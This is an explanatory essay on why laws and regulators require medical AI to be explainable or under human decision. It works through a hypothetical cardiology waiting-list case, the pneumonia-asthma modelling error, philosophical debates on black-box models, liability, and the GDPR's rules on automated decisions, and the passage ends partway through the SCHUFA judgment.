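# Why Medical AI Is Often Required to Be Explainable or Subject to Human Decision

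## What does it mean for medical AI to be explainable or under human control?

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from data, or follows rules that experts wrote, to help diagnose, rank, treat or document patients. Many governments do not let such software make serious decisions about a patient on its own. Some of their rules require an explanation of the software's output. Others require that a person make or check the decision, that the manufacturer and the hospital keep records, or that a regulator approve the product before it is sold. A hospital can have an explainable system without human control, or the reverse, although people often talk as if the two were the same.

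In a hypothetical case, a family doctor refers a 58-year-old woman to a hospital heart clinic because she gets breathless on the stairs. The clinic has 210 people waiting. Its software reads her record (the referral letter, old notes, test results, two missed appointments), estimates how urgent her case is, and ranks her 187th. She receives a letter with an appointment five months away.

The woman would first want to know that software was involved in ranking her. Then she would ask what in her record moved her down the list, whether anyone at the clinic looked at the ranking, and how to get it changed. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, voiced similar wishes. One wanted to be able to opt out at any time. Another thought a human should always be in the loop in healthcare, but that automated systems might run alone where less was at stake.

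The cardiologist's questions are more practical. Did the software pick up the line in the letter about symptoms getting worse since last month? And how far should the woman move up because of something that isn't in the record, like what the family doctor said on the phone this morning?

A device regulator is less interested in this one patient than in what the maker intends the software for, how often it ranks an urgent patient low, and whether that happens more to some groups than to others. The answers come from validation, which means testing the system's accuracy on patients whose data its makers didn't use to build it. A data protection authority would turn to the hospital, which is the controller here, meaning the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The patient's record is health data, a specially protected category under European law.

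Courts usually get involved last, after someone has been harmed. If the woman has a heart attack in the third month, a judge will ask who made the decision, what that person knew, and whether anyone can prove it. The legal basis for these questions varies. For Britain, *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Mitchell and Hall, 2020) cites judicial review, which can require a public body to give reasons, and negligence law, which sets a standard for telling patients about risks.

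### What makes a model a black box

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A model can be both. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, so a model that is clear to its engineers may be opaque to a nurse.

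Disclosure cures secrecy. It does nothing for complexity, and a comparison of two models for the heart clinic shows why.

Suppose the clinic used a points score. A patient gets 3 points for chest pain on exertion, 3 for an abnormal heart tracing, and 2 each for being over 60, having had a heart attack, and having symptoms that worsened in the past month. Anyone with 5 or more points gets an appointment within two weeks. The woman has 2 points, for worsening symptoms. She or a judge can check the sum, and the cardiologist can see that nobody has done a heart tracing. An abnormal result would bring her to 5 points, so the obvious next step is to do the tracing. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation.

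A neural network starts by turning the record into a long list of numbers, *x*. It multiplies them by a table of weights, *W*₁, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function *f* (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and feeds what comes out into the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. With three layers the output is

*y* = *f*(*W*₃ *f*(*W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*))).

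Training on past cases sets the model's weights, which may number in the millions or billions. Each step of the calculation is simple arithmetic, but no single weight stands for chest pain, and the effect of an old note about anxiety may depend on the woman's age, her blood results and the wording of the letter all at once. Printing every weight would leave the cardiologist no better informed. Rudin argues that someone who cannot see what a score already takes into account has a hard time judging how much to adjust it for outside information, as with the phone call.

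The network is attractive because it can read the free text of the letter, whereas the points score needs somebody to tick a box. Researchers disagree about whether clinics must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate and sees a trade-off. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, and thinks designers can build some interpretability even into image models without losing accuracy. They are partly discussing different systems. Douglas's include large language models, and a system that reads clinical notes is more like those than like a model that uses a table of blood pressures.

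There is no sharp border between the two kinds of model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, uses three grades in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). A decision tree that users can trace counts as explained. An output with a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most, counts as partially explained. The lowest grade is for logic too complex for its intended audience to understand.

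### Explaining the system, explaining one output, and publishing the test results

The hospital could tell the woman how its software works in general: it estimates the chance that a patient will need treatment within 90 days, using letters, test results and earlier admissions. That description applies to all 210 people on the list, so it doesn't explain why she is 187th. To explain her own result, the hospital would have to give facts about her, for example that her record has no heart tracing and that she missed two appointments.

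With an interpretable model, the calculation already supplies that explanation. A black-box model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. The explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the output, but even a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Rudin warns that a second model used to explain the first may closely copy its outputs while relying on quite different facts. At the heart clinic, such a method might report that the woman ranked low because she is under 60, when the network had used her lack of earlier admissions, which is more common in younger patients, and she would then dispute the wrong factor.

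Transparency is broader than either sort of explanation. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the relevant audiences. That information covers intended use, development, performance and, "when available", the logic behind an output. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. They also want makers to disclose known failures and patient groups that are poorly represented in the data.

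So a product can be very transparent but hardly explainable. The clinic's supplier might publish that it validated the software on 40,000 referrals from two city hospitals, that 6% of the patients who proved urgent were ranked in the bottom half of the list, and that few of the referred patients lived in the countryside. A regulator could learn a lot from those figures, but the woman still would not know why she is 187th. If nobody ever tested the points score, it has the opposite weakness, because everyone can follow the sum but it may be a bad guide to who is ill.

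### Degrees of human involvement

The software can be used with four levels of human involvement. In the first, the cardiologist ranks the referrals and treats the software's score as advice. Software used this way is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. In the second, the software proposes each referral's place on the list, and the cardiologist approves or changes it before the letter goes out. In the third, the software runs the list by itself while someone watches and can stop it. In the fourth, no human sees the case.

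The first two arrangements involve human review, in which a person checks an AI output before it takes effect and can change it. In the last two, the clinic runs an autonomous system, whose output takes effect without a clinician checking the individual case.

Official vocabularies divide this range differently. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software for billing in its *CPT Appendix S*, whose wording a panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data, and augmentative software derives a measure such as a risk score. Only autonomous software, which has three levels, draws conclusions. The table roughly matches these terms with the IMDRF's.

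| Arrangement | At the heart clinic | IMDRF | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides with AI advice | Cardiologist ranks patients with the score in view | Non-autonomous | Assistive or augmentative |
| Human approves each output | Cardiologist accepts or changes each proposed place | Non-autonomous | Autonomous, Level I |
| Human monitors and can stop the system | List runs itself; a doctor can halt it or move a patient | Supervised | Autonomous, Level II or III |
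| No human sees the case | Software ranks and books | Autonomous | No exact match; even Level III expects physician oversight |

The word "autonomous" on a product therefore doesn't reliably show who checks what, since at the AMA's Level I a doctor must still accept or reject every recommendation. Other papers use different numbers of levels. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) uses three levels of automation, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses six.

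In mixed arrangements, the software handles some cases alone and a clinician reviews the rest. The IMDRF describes conditionally autonomous software, which might filter out normal findings by itself and send only abnormal ones to a clinician. If the cardiologist reviews the top 50 referrals and leaves the rest to the software, the clinic can truthfully say that a doctor reviews the list, even though nobody has reviewed patient 187. A wrong ranking hurts the patients who are ranked low, and those are the patients the cardiologist doesn't review.

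Even in the right place, a human reviewer may add very little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), discusses this bias and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally takes but in practice copies from the machine. This matters legally because data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the overseer must have the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. A nurse who has an hour to approve 200 rankings and sees only the scores lacks the relevant information,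 even if the job description grants authority to override. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS therefore asks organisations whether they cap reviewers' workloads. The EDPS also says that a system that frequently needs human intervention to rescue it is not fit to deploy.

### What makes a use high-stakes

The most obvious reason to want medical AI to be explainable or under human control is the severity of the medical situation, and hardly anyone wants either for software that picks the font on an appointment letter. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) calls a situation critical where accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration, and has lower grades called serious and non-serious. It also classifies software by how directly its output determines care. Triage, the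 sorting of patients by urgency, belongs to the middle category, "driving clinical management". On the resulting scale from I to IV, which the FDA reproduces, triage software rates III in a critical situation, II in a serious one and I in a non-serious one. The same ranking program could therefore rate III for suspected heart disease and I for a minor skin complaint.

Urgency increases risk because harm occurs sooner and because, as the IMDRF notes, time pressure can affect the user's ability to reflect on the output.

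A cardiologist can reverse a patient's placement at 187 on the waiting list by dragging the name up the screen, but can't reverse a heart attack that happens during the wait. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, outcomes that damage health do not count as easily reversible. The article lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds uses to one of the Act's high-risk lists, including how many people a system could harm and whether they can realistically opt out. The number of people matters more for software than for doctors, because a flaw in a widely sold program recurs wherever the program runs, while a careless cardiologist misjudges only one clinic's patients.

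This kind of software never physically touches patients, so most of the harm it does is indirect, through late, wrong or missing information. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades uses by the harm they could cause, from administrative errors, through misinformed patients and misguided clinical decisions, up to direct or time-critical harm. Errors in the lower grades can lead to harm in the higher ones. For example, an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, seems to do only clerical work, but if it omits a sentence about worsening symptoms, the referral software will never receive that information.

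### Four legal tools

Lawmakers repeatedly use four kinds of rules to control high-stakes uses of AI. A duty to explain requires the hospital or the manufacturer to give reasons, which may concern the system in general or its output for a particular patient. A duty to have a human decide requires a clinician to judge the output before it takes effect. The patient can then dispute the decision with a person, but may not be given reasons for it. A duty to document requires instructions, test results and logs of who overrode which outputs, and a court will want these records when people remember events differently. Approval before sale requires a regulator to examine the evidence before the product is used on any patient.

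None of the four duties implies the others, and a law can use one in place of another. In *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) describe an eye examination for people with diabetes in which software interprets the retinal images and no physician has to. The FDA had cleared the product beforehand, so review of the system replaced a physician's review of each patient's images. For the heart clinic, a legislature could do the opposite and allow a black-box ranking as long as a cardiologist decides every case. It could also let the list run unattended if the rules are simple enough to print on the appointment letter, or require all four duties. Ordish and colleagues regard European data protection law as only part of the solution, and favour combining it with rights and principles from elsewhere in the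 law, which they expect to increase transparency.

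## What are the reasons for demanding an explanation or a human decision?

Which of these legal tools a legislature should choose depends on what it wants to achieve, and people who want to restrict opaque medical software have several aims. They want to catch errors that tests miss, let patients give informed consent and contest decisions, expose unfair treatment, make sure someone is accountable for harm, and treat patients with respect. Some of these aims are reasons to demand an explanation, and others are reasons to demand a human decision. Better validation would help considerably with a few of them.

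### Finding hidden errors

One argument for using readable models in hospitals when the stakes are high is that a model can predict well on past patients while relying on a pattern that would hurt future ones. People have a good chance of noticing that pattern if they can read the model, but not if they see only its outputs and accuracy score.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random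 patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the records. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk. The model's data included whether a patient had asthma but not whether they received intensive care. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide admissions would have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care to survive.

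Nobody could read a rule like this in the neural network, but the researchers reasoned that if the simpler program had found the pattern, the network had found it too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They worried more about errors nobody had spotted. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma error too, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive.

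Caruana and colleagues later went back to 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died, with a newer kind of readable model. It calculates a patient's probability of death, *p*, from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

Here *β*₀ is the starting score for an average patient. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one factor, such as age, adds or takes away. Each *f*ⱼₖ does the same for a pair of factors, which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model had 46 single factors and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 pictures.

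The starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else is average, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. If the asthma curve subtracted 0.4 (an invented figure), the same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 22%. A doctor looking at the curve would see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk.

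Caruana and colleagues noticed this. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause, since such patients may get treatment earlier. The designers had centred each curve on zero, so an editor could delete the asthma curve without shifting the average prediction. Deleting it isn't a complete fix, because the records also had a column for wheezing, which could carry part of the same pattern. A doctor who instead redraws the curve to make asthma dangerous has to pick a number that can't be estimated from the data.

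### Could testing have found the asthma error?

Ordinary validation would have missed the error and even given the model a better score for it. The researchers had set aside 4,352 patients for testing, but these came from the same data as the training patients. Asthma patients in the test group had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so predicting a low risk for them was accurate. Measuring accuracy separately for asthma patients would not have revealed the error either.

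A trial in which the model decided who went home would probably have exposed the error, but through the deaths of asthma patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) noted that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. It would require withholding intensive treatment from people who needed it.

Two safer tests might have worked. Testers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, left everything else alone, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. This test works on a black box, and they could have tried it on all 46 factors. They would still have needed a doctor to say which results made no medical sense, and the test is much harder to use on thousands of words of clinical notes. The second test is a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody follows. Doctors could have compared those recommendations with their own decisions,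 and they would have found that the software recommended sending home asthma patients whom they had sent to intensive care.

The pneumonia case therefore supports readable models, but it also supports more imaginative testing and, to some extent, human review. A doctor deciding individual admissions might well have refused to send an asthma patient home, but might not have noticed that the software slightly underestimated the risk for people with a history of chest pain. Reading a model also has limits, because the rule-learning program of the 1990s never learned the chest pain pattern. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk on this work, the researchers recognised that problem only when they saw the newer model.

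The philosopher Alex John London argues instead that the network correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals normally provide. He thinks the mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who can safely go home, and that each model should be approved only for the exact decision on which it has been tested. This advice is sound, but the project's purpose was to guide admissions, and the researchers needed a readable rule to discover that their data couldn't show who could safely go home.

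### Is tested accuracy enough?

London argued more broadly in 2019 that critics hold software to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients have sometimes suffered when doctors trusted a good explanation over evidence. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Doctors' judgements are often opaque too, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons. Since a less accurate model misses more disease, London considers a blanket preference for simple models a prejudice that can lead to patients' deaths.

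The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because a drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't, whereas the pneumonia network had only been shown to predict the outcomes of past patients. London recognises this difference and wants trials that compare software with standard care on results that matter to patients, followed by regular audits.

A trial of an AI system in one hospital is also weaker evidence for the next hospital than a drug trial would be. The *Research Engagement Report* (2026) of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare records a discussion with eight organisations, most of them companies in the field. Participants pointed out that one system can carry different risks in different places, depending on local data, working practices and patients.

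Rudin would deny that a hospital usually has to choose between accuracy and a readable model. If a readable model is just as accurate as a black box, London's warning about missed disease is no reason to reject it. The pneumonia data support Rudin. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, while two black-box methods reached 0.846 and 0.849. The readable model also roughly equalled the 1990s neural network, which had beaten logistic regression (0.843) by about 0.02 on these patients.

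Rudin adds that interpreting a model can make it more accurate, because people find mistakes in the data and fix them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing methods differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Caruana and colleagues also found a problem in the pneumonia records when they investigated an odd shape in the heart-rate curve. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

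London's warning matters more for the choice researchers faced in the 1990s, before the newer readable models existed. On the dataset where the network led by 0.09, insisting on logistic regression meant accepting many more wrong predictions. The warning may matter again for software that reads free text. Readable models also become harder to understand as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. It was as accurate as the best black box they tried (0.783 against 0.784), but they looked only at the six factors that contributed most for each of three patients and did not try to examine the whole model.

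A third position comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an output if a reliable process produced it, even when nobody can follow that process. As an example they imagine software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors may believe that a dose is right because the software usually gets doses right. Evidence of reliability can come from four places:

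- validation and similar checks against known results;
- tests of whether the results hold up when details of the model change;
- the record of earlier uses, including failures;
- the judgement of experts.

They also doubt that explanations solve the problem. If a second program explains why a black box classified a mole as a melanoma, the doctor has to decide whether to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. Rudin shares this distrust but concludes the opposite, that hospitals should replace the black box with a readable model.

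Whether the pneumonia network would have counted as reliable by these four standards depends on the job it was being tested for. It was reliable for predicting deaths under normal care but unreliable for deciding whom to send home. It had passed validation, but it had no record of earlier use, and experts had no way to look inside it. Tests that changed details of the model might have missed the misleading pattern, since the pattern was in the data. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency can be a further sign of reliability, so their position is closer to Rudin's than their title suggests.

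Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose an accurate program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program and are trying to be safe, and the prediction alone can't settle who is right. For this reason Durán and Jongsma want people to stay involved even when the software is reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

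Other philosophers have replied to London that a prediction helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it well and the patient accepts it. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health than a more accurate black box. A later section covers experiments on whether this happens. Explanations can also mislead doctors. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, warns that showing which factors influenced a prediction does not establish a biological cause. A doctor who learned only that asthma lowered the predicted risk might conclude that asthma protects the lungs.

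The dispute has narrowed somewhat. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. That seems about right for hidden errors, because a doctor who reviews each case gives some protection against a pattern like the asthma one. Without that doctor, the testing has to be much better.

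### Informed consent

Patients have the right to refuse treatment, and their consent means little unless they understand what matters to the choice. Some argue that if software recommended the treatment, its reasons matter to the choice. A doctor can't pass on those reasons if the software is a black box, so on this view consent requires an explanation.

The premise that the software's reasons matter is doubtful. A patient deciding whether to have heart surgery needs to know the chance of dying in the operation, the chance of feeling better, and the alternatives. Few patients ask how the surgeon weighed their age against their blood pressure. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that doctors must be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, but need not be able to explain the algorithm.

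A patient needs to know what goal the software is designed to achieve. It might rank treatments by how long they extend life, when the patient would rather have less pain and fewer months in hospital. But the supplier can state that goal in one sentence, even for a black box. Durán and Jongsma suggest that software should list several suitable treatments, and that the software or a doctor should add their risks and side effects. They attribute the threat to the patient's freedom to a lack of options, which a fully readable program could also cause.

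The need for consent is therefore a reason to tell patients that software is involved, what it is meant to achieve and how well it performed in tests, and to let them talk with someone who can ask what they value. It is only a weak reason to require an explanation of each output. This is consistent with focus groups that the charity National Voices ran for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The 26 participants were young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. They wanted plain-language information, a person to speak to and a way to opt out where needed, and they cared more about accountability for harm than about technical explanations. The groups were small, with only six people with a learning disability, but their requests were modest, and a hospital could meet most of them with a leaflet and a phone line.

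### The ability to contest a decision

The woman ranked 187th at the heart clinic has a stronger claim to an explanation. If the ranking is wrong, she should be able to get it corrected. For that, she needs an explanation of which facts counted against her, so that she can argue her case, and a human with the power to change the result.

A large share of errors are probably mundane, and software that needs a lot of information gives staff many chances to make them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error on their form (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

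Patients could find many such mistakes if the hospital showed them the inputs. The woman could see that the software had recorded two missed appointments when the clinic had cancelled one of them. She could have the entry corrected without knowing how much weight the network gives to missed appointments. But she would need to know the weight to judge whether the correction was worth the trouble, or to argue that missed appointments shouldn't count at all.

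She could also win without any explanation if a cardiologist who had not seen the ranking reviewed her record. This would take perhaps fifteen minutes, and it works equally well for a black box. But it helps only patients who complain, and someone who doesn't know why she is 187th has little reason to suspect a mistake. The wish to let patients contest decisions is therefore a stronger reason to explain individual results than consent is. It is also a reason to require a human decision, but a doctor can make that decision after a patient objects instead of approving all 210 places in advance.

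### Detecting unfair treatment

Software may serve some groups of patients worse than others, and the patients it fails usually can't tell. Rudin argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, because people who can read the model can see which facts it uses and object to the unfair ones.

This is true when the unfair factor is obvious, but often it isn't. Suppose the heart clinic's software ranks patients lower for missing appointments. That doesn't look discriminatory, but people who can't take time off work or who live far from a bus route miss more appointments, so they would wait longer for reasons unrelated to their hearts. The clinic could discover this without examining how the model works, by sorting urgent patients by income or postcode and comparing how many from each group the software had ranked low.

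An unfaithful explanation can misidentify the cause of a problem. Rudin argues that this happened when ProPublica journalists accused COMPAS of racial bias. They built a simpler model that took race into account and treated that model as evidence of how COMPAS worked. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so COMPAS may have used those without using race itself. People could still object to the unequal results, but removing race from the program would not change them if the program never used it.

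A doctor who reviews cases one at a time can't easily notice any of this. The cardiologist who moves one patient up the list sees a single ranking that looks too low, and has no way of knowing that patients from one part of the city are ranked too low twice as often as others.

Concern for fairness is mainly a reason to validate the software separately for each group, and to repeat this after the software is in use. Healthcare professionals who spoke to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare consistently described unrepresentative data as a threat to patient safety, so regulators should test for it. Explanations become useful once someone has found a gap between groups and needs to know which factor causes it.

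### Responsibility when a patient is harmed

1. When a decision harms a patient, somebody should answer for it.
2. Software cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if that person controlled it and understood it well enough.
4. Therefore a person should make the decision and should understand the software's output.

The second premise holds in law, at least in England and Wales. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce of lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, traces the two conditions in the third premise, control and knowledge, back to Aristotle. A doctor who lacks control or knowledge through no fault of their own has an excuse.

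The main objection is that a rule can put a human in place without giving them any control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had limited control over what an automated system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The ethnography organisation EPIC describes Elish's moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

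Suppose the heart clinic's cardiologist has to approve 200 rankings in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each patient. The woman has a heart attack while waiting, and the hospital's records show that the cardiologist clicked "approve". The hospital can name the cardiologist in court, and the supplier can point out that a doctor made the final decision, but nobody has made the ranking any safer.

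Giving the doctor more time doesn't fully solve this. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a paper on moral responsibility, describes a problem for doctors who must check software that is supposed to detect things they cannot. They are at fault if a patient is harmed because they followed a wrong output or overruled a correct one, and with an opaque system they can't tell which situation they are in. A doctor who bears all the blame would then be justified in not using the software at all, and patients would lose its benefits.

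Durán and Jongsma are less worried. They point out that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners, although few could explain everything that happens inside one. The comparison is limited, since a doctor can often see that a scan has gone wrong because the image is blurred or the patient moved, while a mistaken urgency score of 14% looks the same as a correct one.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies Elish's concern to the law and warns that doctors could unfairly absorb legal liability for errors over which they have limited control. The phrase "liability sinks" came up again two years later at an industry discussion held by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, where participants raised strong concerns about overburdening healthcare professionals. These concerns are notable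 coming from companies, which would benefit if the blame fell on doctors.

The literature still mostly leaves responsibility with the doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 13 papers that took this position and only two that noted how much influence had shifted to suppliers, developers and workflow designers. But in every group of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson. One public body, quoted in HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), proposed that manufacturers answer for the design, healthcare providers for safe deployment, and clinicians for their clinical judgement.

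*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European article from October 2026, compares three ways to assign legal liability. The law could partly protect doctors who reasonably rely on certified software, but this may encourage them to follow it too readily. It could treat the software as only a tool and hold doctors fully liable, but this lets developers and hospitals shift the risks of systems they control onto doctors. Or a common fund could compensate patients without proof of fault. Patients would get money more easily, but companies might have less reason to prevent harm. The article concludes that none of the three is sufficient and argues for spreading accountability over several layers.

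The argument from responsibility is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests. It shows that somebody must answer for harm, but that could be the manufacturer or the hospital. It supports requiring a human decision when the person deciding has the time, information and authority to overrule the AI, and requiring an explanation when it would help that person recognise a bad output. If the clinic can't provide those conditions, requiring a doctor's signature makes matters worse, because everyone else can then blame the doctor.

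### Respect for the person

The remaining argument applies even if the software makes no mistakes. Patients are people with their own reasons and circumstances, and respecting them means that someone considers those circumstances and is prepared to justify a serious decision to them. If a program decides alone, nobody does this, so a human should make the decision and give reasons for it.

People don't generally feel insulted when a machine counts their blood cells without a doctor watching, so the argument can't cover every automated step. It is much stronger for decisions that involve a choice between values, such as whether to continue a painful treatment. In the National Voices groups, unpaid carers stressed that AI misses emotional context and nuance and that human judgement is essential. People with a learning disability wanted firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions.

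But a human decision can be disrespectful too. A doctor who spends 18 seconds on a patient's file has hardly considered that patient's circumstances. If the software would have caught a tumour that the doctor missed, the patient may not feel respected by the doctor's involvement. The argument supports giving patients a real conversation with someone who can act on what they say, and reasons they can understand. These reasons need to justify the decision rather than describe the calculation. "We think you can safely wait because your tests were normal and your symptoms are stable" is more useful to a patient than a list of weights, as long as it is true. Validation is relevant to this argument only because it shows what the patient would give up by insisting on a human.

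### What the World Health Organization and the British public ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines several of these reasons in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health. Its first principle is to protect human autonomy, meaning that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The WHO also asks for transparency and explainability, and for responsibility and accountability, including effective ways for people to question decisions based on algorithms and obtain redress. Trust is another reason. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, which came out of an expert workshop, lists the WHO among the bodies that stress that AI must be trustworthy to be used effectively in healthcare. It also cites scholars who think trust in AI depends more on human factors than on technical ones.

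*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British charity the Health Foundation, gives some idea of how people in Britain weigh these aims. In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos brought together 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants heard from experts, discussed real uses of AI and worked out what regulators should put first.

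Participants ranked accuracy highest. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, they generally expected software to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be in a real-world setting with enough time. This is a demanding standard because clinicians often lack that time. Participants liked the idea of shorter waits but saw speed as a secondary benefit, to be pursued only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They accepted lighter rules for administrative software than for diagnosis.

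London could cite these participants for putting accuracy first, but they also wanted a human involved, particularly in diagnosis. The government press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), which announced the Commission's recommendations, lists human oversight among the resulting principles as "a critical condition" for using AI.

Seventy-eight people are too few to represent a country, and they might choose differently after eight months on a waiting list than they did in a workshop. "Oversight" could also mean either that a doctor approves every diagnosis or that someone monitors the error rates and can switch the software off. Participants generally saw AI as a tool to support clinicians rather than replace them, which suggests that many meant a doctor's approval. They also wanted continuous monitoring after deployment and regulators who could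 step in when something went wrong.

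## When does European data protection law restrict automated decisions about patients?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software takes alone, and the restriction is tighter when the decision uses health data. The regulation has applied since 2018 and governs how banks, employers and hospitals use personal data. The people Ipsos consulted could ask for human oversight without specifying how much the human had to do, but a court applying the GDPR has to be more exact. The two leading judgments both concern people whom companies turned away because of a credit score, rather than hospital patients.

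The central provision, Article 22 of the GDPR, gives everyone "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition in principle. A hospital that lets software make such a decision without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no patient objects.

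### What counts as a solely automated decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and in the SCHUFA case the Court gave the word a broad meaning. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

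The German court handling the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

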